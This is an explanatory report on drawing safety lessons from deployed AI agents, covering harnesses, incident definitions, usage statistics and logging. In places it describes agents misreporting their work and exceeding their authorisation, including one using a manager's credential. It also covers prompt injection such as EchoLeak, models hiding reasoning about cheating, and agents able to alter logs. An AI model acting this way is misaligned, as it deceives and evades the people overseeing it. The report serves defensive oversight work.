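# Drawing safety guidance and design heuristics from deployed AI agents

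## What deployed AI agents are and what a lesson from them looks like

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing or deleting files, or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent takes these actions itself, within the access its operator has given it. *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes agents moving rapidly from research prototypes to production-scale deployments in software engineering, finance and scientific discovery. These deployments produce usage data, near misses and accidents. Drawing guidance from them means working out why an agent failed or succeeded in one deployment and turning the answer into a rule that people can use in other deployments.

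### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the example of an expense claim, in which a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop applies to the expense claim.

The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The harness combines the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of what the agent may do into a prompt, which it sends to the model, the trained system that generates text. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as submitting the hotel receipt to the expense system, which the model cannot access directly.

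An agent may need permission before it carries out an action the model has requested. Users of Anthropic's desktop and web products can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". If submitting a claim needs approval, the user sees an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the action before the agent takes it. Suppose the user agrees, the harness runs the call, and the expense system flags the hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The harness adds that result to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt doesn't include the cap, so the model's next output might be a question about whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The loop continues until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that this closing message is often not the main output, which for a coding agent is usually the code it has changed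 on someone's machine. In the expense example, the closing message can read well even if the expense claim is wrong.

An agent's limits may cover less than a user assumes. The Codex prompt describes a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. That sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. So an agent in a strict sandbox can still have an unrestricted connection to a company database.

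Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers and databases the agent acts in. Liu argues that an agent's capability belongs to the model and the harness together. One piece of evidence is WildClawBench, a benchmark in which the same task in the same workspace can have a different result when the harness is changed. An account of an agent's failure is therefore incomplete if it covers only the model.

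### Live use, tests and near misses

A deployed agent works with real users, data and consequences, whereas in a test an evaluator chooses the task and the surroundings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), presented as the first large-scale empirical study of production agents, drew on interviews with 20 deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the production agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and practitioners deliberately kept autonomy low to keep operations stable. Most deployment experience from 2025 therefore comes from short, supervised runs, and its lessons may carry over badly to an agent that works unattended for hours.

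Agents can also do damage while they are being tested. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). (The title says "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. They say such an incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and may or may not affect an outside party.

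An incident, in the more common sense, requires harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events involving agent use that directly or indirectly cause harm. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Name it to tame it*, also covers harm from malfunctions and lists the types of harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The OECD's term "hazard" is wider because it includes circumstances as well as events, so a dangerous setting that nobody has yet encountered is a hazard but not a near miss.

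These differences change incident counts. For example, prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Ezell and colleagues use it as a standard example of how agent incidents happen. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't consider them the primary cause of a control incident. Two databases built on these definitions would give different failure rates even if they covered the same agents.

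### One wrong deletion, from lesson to design pattern

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles support tickets. A customer named Maria Lopez asks the company to delete her account, but the database holds two customers with that name. The agent searches for the name, picks the wrong record and sends a delete command. The command goes through because the agent's credential, the digital key a program uses to get access, covers the whole database. The other Maria Lopez loses her account and order history.

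That is an incident. The same mistake with the same credential would have been a near miss if the database had rejected the command because the wrong Maria Lopez had an order in transit.

Older security definitions fit this case poorly because the agent did not break into anything. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of comments sent to NIST, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both complained that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident depends in part on whether something jeopardised information "without lawful authority", and here the retailer itself had granted the authority.

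A **lesson** is a claim about why something went wrong or right in a particular deployment. For the retailer, one lesson might be that the agent could delete the wrong customer because its credential reached every record. That claim could be mistaken or incomplete. Another possible lesson is that the search matched on a name when it should have matched on a customer number. Both fit categories from Ezell and colleagues, who list excessive tool access among "contextual" factors and misreading information among "cognitive errors". Both lessons may be true, but they call for different repairs.

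A **heuristic** is a short rule for building or running agents that applies a lesson beyond the case it came from. The wording matters. "Give the agent access to the customer table only" would not have prevented the deletion, because both women are in the customer table. "Limit the credential to the record the ticket identifies, and withdraw it when the ticket closes" would have prevented it, provided that something other than the agent identifies the record. If the agent chooses the record and then receives a credential for it, the agent can still delete the wrong one. The second rule also applies to other agents. An agent that issues refunds needs access to one payment, and one that answers a complaint rarely needs the whole mailbox.

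The **principle** behind the rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. A principle is a general aim that many heuristics serve, and security engineers followed this one long before they applied it to agents. The retailer could not have decided from the principle alone whether to restrict access by table or by record.

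A **framework** is an organised set of risks, practices or controls published for many organisations to use. Two examples are Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) and the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which groups ten practices into five stages from preparation to reporting. The agencies put least privilege in the preparation stage. A retailer that finds its new rule there will also find nearby items it may lack, such as a way to rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity.

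A **design pattern** is a reusable technical solution to a recurring problem, described with its conditions and drawbacks. The retailer could put a small service between the agent and the database. The ticketing system gives this service the customer number of the person who logged in to open the ticket, and the service issues a key that opens only that customer's record for ten minutes. A deletion hides the record for thirty days before erasing it. This arrangement reduces the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, from the entire customer base to one person. It works only where customers log in, so an emailed request with just a name must be handled another way. It also gives the retailer one more component to maintain and is useless for bulk work such as merging duplicate accounts. Liu finds real systems converging on such arrangements, including scoped tool permissions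 and controlled writes, and describes them as responses to practical failures in long-running agents.

### Where the practice comes from

Other fields worked this way first. Ezell and colleagues take aviation, healthcare and industrial operations as their models, where formal reporting systems collect reports of accidents and near misses, and investigators look for root causes and recurring patterns. Aviation investigators, for example, trace a crash past the pilot's error to supervision and company organisation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries for the same purpose. Software engineering has a simpler practice, in which the team that ran a service writes a review after an outage of what happened and what it will change. Both traditions apply to agents because agents are software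 that takes actions people used to take.

### Guidance written before the deployments

Guidance can also come from reasoning in advance. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wanted society to agree on baseline practices for everyone involved with an agent: the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a system on it, and the user. They give the example of a hypothetical assistant that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have chosen not to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on human consent, so each can blame the others. An agreed baseline would make it possible to see who had fallen short, and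 the paper holds that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

Its seven practices are:

- **Suitability.** The deployer or user checks that the agent can do the intended task reliably, as far as possible end to end and in realistic conditions.
- **Constraints and approval.** People approve high-stakes actions, and some actions stay off limits altogether.
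- **Default behaviour.** Where instructions run out, the agent errs towards the least disruptive action or asks.
- **Legibility.** The user can see the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions.
- **Automatic monitoring.** A second AI system reviews what the first one does.
- **Attributability.** An identifier ties the agent to someone accountable.
- **Interruptibility.** The user can shut the agent down at any time, along with any further agents it has started.

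Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that their seven practices are provisional. They list open questions after each one and say that none covers protecting agents from hijacking by attackers. Their evidence is mostly hypothetical, with an occasional early case such as a troubleshooting agent whose builder tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. They describe increasingly agentic systems as still "on the horizon".

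Large deployments came later. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, and that August Anthropic still described agents as just emerging. By May 2026, CISA (2026) was describing agentic systems as increasingly part of mission-critical environments in its announcement of joint guidance with agencies in four other countries.

Approval prompts are a case where reasoning identified a problem and a possible remedy, and running a product led to a different remedy. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues worried that a user facing many decisions would approve each one too quickly to think about it, and they asked how to keep approval from becoming automatic. They mentioned minimum review times as one possibility and left the question open. Anthropic later reported that users do sometimes tune the prompts out on tasks with dozens of actions. It introduced Plan Mode in its coding product,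 Claude Code, to show the user the whole intended plan for editing and approval before anything happens. How well Plan Mode works is less clear. Anthropic says that users tend to want to judge the overall strategy, which is a finding about preference, and its post doesn't report how many harmful actions people caught this way that they would otherwise have missed.

Reasoning in advance still has one clear advantage over learning from deployed agents, since it can address failures that haven't happened yet. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases. If a shared fault took down every copy at once, loan approvals would stop, and the company would have had little reason to hire more staff after months of smooth running.

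The retailer can follow a natural order in learning from failures that do turn up in use. First, it observes its agent in ordinary use so that it knows how many deletions go right. When one goes wrong, it records the ticket, the search, the command and what the credential gave access to before anyone changes the settings. It keeps looking for causes after finding a plausible one. It compares the case with others at its own and other companies to see whether broad credentials keep turning up. Then it writes a heuristic and tests it, ideally by replaying the Maria Lopez ticket under the new rule. It maps the rule onto principles, frameworks and design patterns so that other people can find and reuse it. Finally, it judges which agents and tasks the rule applies to, and how strong a conclusion one lost account can support.

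## What to observe while agents are in use

The retailer whose agent deleted the wrong Maria Lopez knows about one bad deletion. If the agent carried out 50 deletions that month, the failure rate is 2%, and the retailer should probably switch the feature off. If it carried out 50,000, the rate is 0.002%, which may be lower than the rate for the staff who used to do the job. To calculate the rate, the retailer needs to know the exposure, meaning the number of runs, actions or hours in which the failure could have occurred, so it has to record ordinary use as well as failures.

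Even 50,000 may be the wrong denominator, because the mistake was possible only when two customers shared a name. If that happened in five of the 50,000 requests, the agent got one in five of them wrong, and the overall error rate is low mostly because such requests are rare. Records of successful runs also help rule out false explanations. If the agent also searched by name before every correct deletion, searching by name can't fully explain the wrong one.

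### A developer's view of its own agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large public example of data on ordinary use, drawn from two sources. One is the company's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Anthropic's models. A random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API covers thousands of customers. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into a session, so it can see the conversation that led up to a call but nothing that happened afterwards. In the retailer's case, it would see the ticket, the search and the delete command, but not the complaint.

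The other source is Claude Code. Anthropic runs this product itself, so it can follow a session from start to finish and measure how long the agent works and when people step in. But it is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude, the company's model, classify it. For each API call, Claude judged whether a person was involved and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The researchers checked its judgments against internal data where they could.

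### What changes as users gain experience

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. A safeguard that relies on an approval prompt will therefore be missing from a large share of sessions, and most often from those of the heaviest users.

The figure doesn't show that those users were right to trust the agent. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to accumulating trust, but notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may be people getting round to changing a setting. The heaviest users may also have been readier to delegate from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five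 a day.

Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. More experienced users interrupted in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a decent argument for building a good stop button and a clear view of what the agent is doing, but weaker evidence that the supervision works. Experienced users may set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more human input. Beginners can also stop a bad command without interrupting the agent, by refusing its approval prompt.

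An interruption doesn't always mean the agent failed. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Two studies of people at work give more reason for caution. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents on tasks where the work could contain a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on reading an agent's displayed reasoning because it takes too much time or attention.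 A team can infer from a high interruption rate that its users are active, but it needs tasks with known mistakes to find out whether users catch them.

### Safeguards, people and irreversible actions

Three figures from the API sample make agents sound well controlled. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

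The 80% figure is good evidence that having some safeguard is normal practice, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard covers the dangerous action. The retailer might require approval for refunds but not for deletions, and its agent would still count as having "at least one" safeguard.

The 73% figure for calls with human involvement is an upper bound. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a user's message that the agent is moderating. The remaining 27% is therefore roughly a minimum for the share of calls with no human visibly in charge. It doesn't measure how much work goes unreviewed, because Anthropic's customers may check an agent's output later in systems that Anthropic can't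 see.

Humans were also less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A company that plans around the average level of oversight will therefore have less oversight than it expects on its hardest tasks.

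About 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled, or roughly 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible. This supports investing in undo tools, since most actions seem to be recoverable. But the share of jobs with an irreversible outcome could be higher. Anthropic sampled by tool call, so a coding job with hundreds of file edits counts far more than a job with three calls. For example, if an agent looks up 49 facts and then emails a customer, only 2% of its actions are irreversible, but every run ends with an irreversible action.

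The three percentages also don't show how much the categories overlap. The totals would be the same whether people approved nearly all the irreversible actions or hardly any of them. Several of the highest-risk groups of actions appear to be security evaluations, which Anthropic couldn't separate from production use. Its privacy rules also removed any group with too few calls or customers. That protection is reasonable, but it hides unusual uses that a company looking for new kinds of failure would want to see.

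### What researchers outside Anthropic found

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. In about 46% of turns, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. A team that counted only interruptions would miss around nine-tenths of the dissatisfaction users expressed.

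The two studies disagree on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic treats these stops as an important kind of oversight. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

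Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Baumann and colleagues give a call to Claude Code's question tool as an example of an agent-initiated question. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping is broader and includes gathering test results and requesting missing credentials. The users also differ, since about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Until someone applies one definition to both datasets, a company shouldn't rely on its agent to ask when it is unsure.

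*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines part of the SWE-chat data with other public logs, so its findings aren't fully independent of SWE-chat. It identifies 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, defining a breakdown as a case where the developer visibly pushed back. About 90% only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent exceeding its authorisation, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation.

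Tang and colleagues warn against concluding from this that coding agents are safe, because 91% of the visibly resolved breakdowns needed the developer to object first. Without a watchful developer, the damage might be different. They also found that nearly 23% of breakdowns involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by claiming success too early, so a team can't use the agent's closing message to count successes.

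Both datasets omit cases where failures are likely. If a developer silently fixes the agent's code, Tang and colleagues have no breakdown to count. If a developer abandons the session's output entirely, the log never reaches SWE-chat. The sessions Baumann and colleagues captured had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, but they estimated that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9.

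### Choosing the measure of exposure

Suppose 500 employees of a company use a coding agent. In April they run 10,000 sessions of about 40 actions each, a realistic length given that Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical Claude Code session and around ten actions per user prompt. Twenty of the sessions go wrong, each for a different person. By October the same employees are giving the agent longer jobs. They run 5,000 sessions of 160 actions each, and 25 go wrong, again for different people.

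| | April | October | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 25 | |
| Per action | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Down 38% |
| Per session | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 | 2.5 times as high |
| Per user | 1 in 25 | 1 in 20 | Up 25% |

The agent became more reliable per action but less reliable per session. The rate per action helps the company decide whether a particular command needs approval, while the rate per session is better for deciding whether to hand over a whole job. The rate per user shows how many employees will experience a failure in a month, which depends on how the failures are clustered. If all 20 of April's failures had happened to two people, the rate per user would have been 1 in 250.

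Published figures show the same effect. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per turn for agents built into a code editor and 0.051 for agents that developers run from the command line, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. But command-line sessions have more turns, and the category shares they report for the two settings imply a much smaller gap per session, with roughly 0.85 breakdowns in the editor and 0.68 on the command line. Neither measure reflects that the command-line breakdowns were also more likely to affect something beyond the code itself, such as a live website.

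Long and parallel runs make the choice harder. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers use of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026, though it is more about adoption than oversight. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents working at once. A failure rate per user would count these two people equally, though one had about 28 times as many agent-hours. Johnston and colleagues suggest that counts of users, chats and messages may become less informative as agents spread, and that researchers may need to track running time, task complexity and the number of agents working in parallel.

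Their running-time figures exclude non-interactive runs, such as those started by a batch script. Anthropic also excluded non-interactive use from its later study, though it called such use a substantial share of activity. An agent that processes tickets unattended overnight falls into this category, so its operator has to measure its failure rate rather than rely on either company's.

It is safest to store raw counts of actions, sessions, users and running hours, and to calculate rates afterwards. The company can also count specific opportunities for a failure, such as deletion requests where two customers share a name. These counts will often be small, and finding no failures among a few opportunities doesn't establish that the true rate is zero.

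### Signals to collect

A count of user reactions should leave out ordinary conversation, which would otherwise inflate the number of failures. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users from recorded coding sessions, has a workable rule for this. It counts a message as pushback if the person corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent because of what it did. It doesn't count answers to the agent's questions, next steps given after the agent has finished, or information the agent could not have had.

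Five signals are worth collecting from the start:

- Interruptions per turn, with the reason for each. A correction should not go in the same column as impatience or a change of plan.
- Refused approvals, as a share of the approval prompts that users saw. Each refusal should be stored with the action it stopped, since some will be near misses. Approvals are weaker evidence, because people may click through without reading.
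- Questions from the agent, per turn, with the user's answer. If users nearly always give the same answer, the agent may not need to ask. The cases where it should have asked and didn't will appear under corrections and complaints.
- Reversals, such as restored records, undone edits and discarded code. These have to come from the systems the agent changes, because users often undo things without telling it. Some discarding is normal drafting: Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents produced survived into the version developers saved.
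- Complaints, including those from people who never used the agent. The Maria Lopez who lost her account had not opened a ticket, so her complaint would arrive by another route, perhaps weeks later. Staff can trace it to the right session only if the agent's records include the customer number it acted on.

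## What to record when something goes wrong

Suppose the Maria Lopez who lost her account complains three weeks after the deletion. By then the retailer has rewritten the agent's instructions twice, and its model supplier has released an update. Rerunning the old ticket would only show how today's agent handles it, and even an unchanged agent can respond differently to the same request. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this obstacle to forensic work. An investigator therefore depends on what the retailer saved at the time.

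### Three kinds of evidence

Ezell and colleagues sort the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools.

An **activity log** is a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results. The model's log covers the standing instructions, the user's request, anything the agent read from outside, the actions it took and its reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working towards an answer). Ezell and colleagues want the same record for every other component, because the harness can lose information before it reaches the model. Suppose the database returned both Maria Lopezes and the harness passed on only the first. The model's log would show only one customer, so the deletion would look sensible. An investigator would need the harness's log to learn that there was a second.

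**System documentation** covers the exact versions of the model and harness, their settings, and a log of what changed between versions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model overly flattering. OpenAI explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Nobody could have formed that hypothesis without a list of the changes. In severe cases, investigators may also need access to the version of the system that failed so they can rerun it.

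**Tool details** include what each tool is, what it lets the agent do, how the agent got access, and its state before and after the agent used it. Some of this never appears in an activity log. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Investigators can check user prompts and retrieved text to see whether the circumstances of the run contributed to a failure, and harness logs and change logs to see whether the system's design did. A retailer that keeps only the ticket and the agent's closing message can't find out whether the harness was at fault.

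### The first report and the investigator's file

Much of this evidence is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues put some of it in the incident report and have developers and deployers keep the rest on file for investigators who request it.

| | In the first report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A redacted version, or the relevant parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
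| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation documents, change logs, harness code |
| Tools | Name, version, abilities, instructions and access requirements | Every call attempted, what came back, how the agent got access, the tool's state, any errors |

The retailer can't fill in the right-hand column alone because only the model's developer has the training documents, but the retailer can make the developer's search easier. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation ID to a complaint, which its staff can use to find the matching log.

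EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what investigators lose without the second column. An attacker's email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data, because its filters caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could say only that Copilot may have failed to tell hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have recognized them and complied anyway. These problems need different fixes. A reasoning trace might have shown which one occurred, but the public advisories didn't include one.

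### Memory, identity and permitted autonomy

Some agents carry information from one session to the next or pass work to other agents, and their records need more fields. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry to list what a report should contain when someone compromises an agent's security. They add three things to the list from Ezell and colleagues:

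- everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, since someone may have tampered with that memory long before the failure
- the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that started the task to the one that acted, and the points at which one component trusted another
- the structure of any group of agents, and the messages they exchanged.

They also ask for several facts both as designed and as they were during the incident. The retailer's agent used its delete command on one customer, but its credential gave it access to every record. A report that listed only the tools and access the agent used would understate the risk. Autonomy can differ in the same way, since an agent may have permission to delete accounts unattended even if a person approved this particular deletion.

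Logs also need to show which agent made each tool call and whose permissions it used. An agent may act with an employee's permissions or through its own account, and if five agents share one account, the database log will show the same name for all of them. Entries need to describe actions in terms a reader can understand, such as "clicked the approve button" rather than the screen coordinates of the click.

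The list is expert opinion. Pustozerova and colleagues call it preliminary, leave open which fields should be mandatory, and don't test whether investigators who have all of them find more causes. The list includes the authentication tokens an agent used, but if a working token is copied into a log, anyone who reads the log can use that token. Recording a reference number for the token instead would allow tracing without that risk.

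### Which events count

On 16 October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published definitions of "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss" that many organisations are likely to borrow. SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for AI.

According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise an explicit or implicit policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one, and neither definition requires harm.

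An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injections or by a deliberately backdoored model, which narrows the count considerably. Four invented events at the retailer illustrate the effect.

| Event | Definition based on harm | Control-incident definition |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden in an email leads the agent to send customers' addresses to an outsider | Incident | Not counted |
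| The agent deletes the wrong Maria Lopez | Incident | Debatable |
| The agent lacks permission for a refund, uses a manager's credential, and pays the right customer the right amount | Not counted | Incident |
| The agent tries the same thing, but the payment system blocks it | Not counted | Near miss |

The wrong deletion is debatable because the agent was carrying out an assigned task and didn't bypass any technical control. But nobody told it to delete that customer, and the retailer surely has an implicit policy against deleting customers who haven't asked for it.

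Suppose the retailer has 20 such events in a year: 12 harmful prompt injections, five wrong deletions and three harmless uses of a credential the agent shouldn't have used. The harm count is 17. The control-incident count is three, or eight if the retailer includes the wrong deletions. If a better filter then halves the prompt injections, the harm count falls to 11 and the control-incident count stays the same.

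The exclusion makes sense for the agencies' main audience, organisations that train and test highly capable agents and need to know when an agent exceeds its bounds without an attacker's help, but it suits a retailer less well. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies harmed by agents. The retailer can avoid the problem by recording who was harmed, who or what directed the action, and which control the action bypassed in separate fields, so that anyone can count incidents with or without the exclusion.

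Judging whether an action was "uninstructed" also depends on the log. If the retailer saves the agent's actions but not the emails it read, a prompt injection will look like the agent acting on its own.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If each event has its own row and related events share a label, they can be counted either way.

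### Evidence that other companies hold

Participants in the NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 found that ordinary security monitoring, which watches networks, devices and logins, can miss prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions. Such monitoring would have missed the wrong deletion because it was a valid command from an authorised account.

Participants also found that outside companies, such as model providers, resellers and cloud hosts, often control the technical records, and that a customer's contract may give it no right to see them. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop suggested several remedies, including audit rights, clauses that require notice of an incident, and commitments to preserve evidence. For the retailer, that means agreeing with its model supplier before signing on how soon the supplier will report a problem, which logs it will hand over, and how long it will keep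 them. These are reasonable requests, but the workshop collected views on what contracts need and didn't compare contracts that had worked with ones that had failed.

Formal guidance will take longer. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response publication. The revision would have one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST may also update its guidance on managing logs. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the plan has no deadlines.

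Even a supplier that handed over everything could show only that the agent requested a deletion. An investigator has to look at the retailer's database to learn what the deletion removed.

### How long to keep the logs

Retention periods vary widely. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. TechRadar's article describes 90 days as typical for companies' audit logs of activity in their own systems.

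The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems, but the EU has deferred its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act's logging articles also don't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even six months may be too short when an attacker builds up a compromise in small steps. An agent that handles retail support tickets is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the retailer has to choose its own retention period.

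Keeping everything for years would be expensive and create a large store of personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can buy things from a user's account. The retailer could keep ordinary sessions for 90 days and any session with a deletion, a refund or an outgoing message for a year. It also needs a way to suspend automatic erasure as soon as someone reports a problem. The National Law Review's article advises companies to reconcile their retention schedules with privacy duties and legal holds before an incident.

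Failed attempts also belong in the log. The agencies' guidance covers rejected actions and tool calls, which ordinary logging can easily omit because they changed nothing. For a near miss, the rejected command may be the main evidence.

### Private data and reasoning traces

Redacting personal data can also remove the evidence of what caused a failure. If the retailer replaces each customer's name with a different code, the reader can't see that both customers were named Maria Lopez, or why the agent confused them. Giving both names the same code, and each account its own number, keeps that information without identifying anyone.

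Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports use fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to cover several reports. This protects people but loses detail. "Wrong record selected" would cover the Maria Lopez case along with dozens of mistakes that have nothing to do with shared names. A workable compromise is to share the category widely and keep the description in the investigator's file.

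They also warn that someone might attack a company to force confidential information into the resulting report. A company that decides in advance which evidence it will store and which it will disclose is harder to exploit this way.

Reasoning traces are the hardest records to handle. They can contain a customer's details and a developer's trade secrets, and voluntary incident databases usually lack them. Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action, so an investigator should check it against the tool calls. The agencies advise having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them.

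The simplest arrangement is to let a few named investigators read the full trace, log each time they open it, and include only the relevant lines in any wider report. Developers also have reason not to train models to produce more acceptable traces, because doing so may make the traces worse as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

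### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

The retailer's agent has a credential for the whole database, so if its activity log is stored there, the agent can erase the log as easily as it erased a customer's record. This could happen by accident, for example if a clean-up job deletes too much. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who controls an agent may use it to alter logs and conceal the attack.

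The agencies' guidance calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs and for keeping agents away from monitoring systems. In practice, the harness should send each entry to separate storage as each event happens, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent should have no credential for that storage.

A second record should come from the system the agent acted on. TechRadar's article recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim to check against the receiving system's log. Tang and colleagues found misreporting among coding agents, which supports this advice. If the agent reports a successful deletion but the database log shows a rejection, the investigator should rely on the log.

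### Late detection and disclosure

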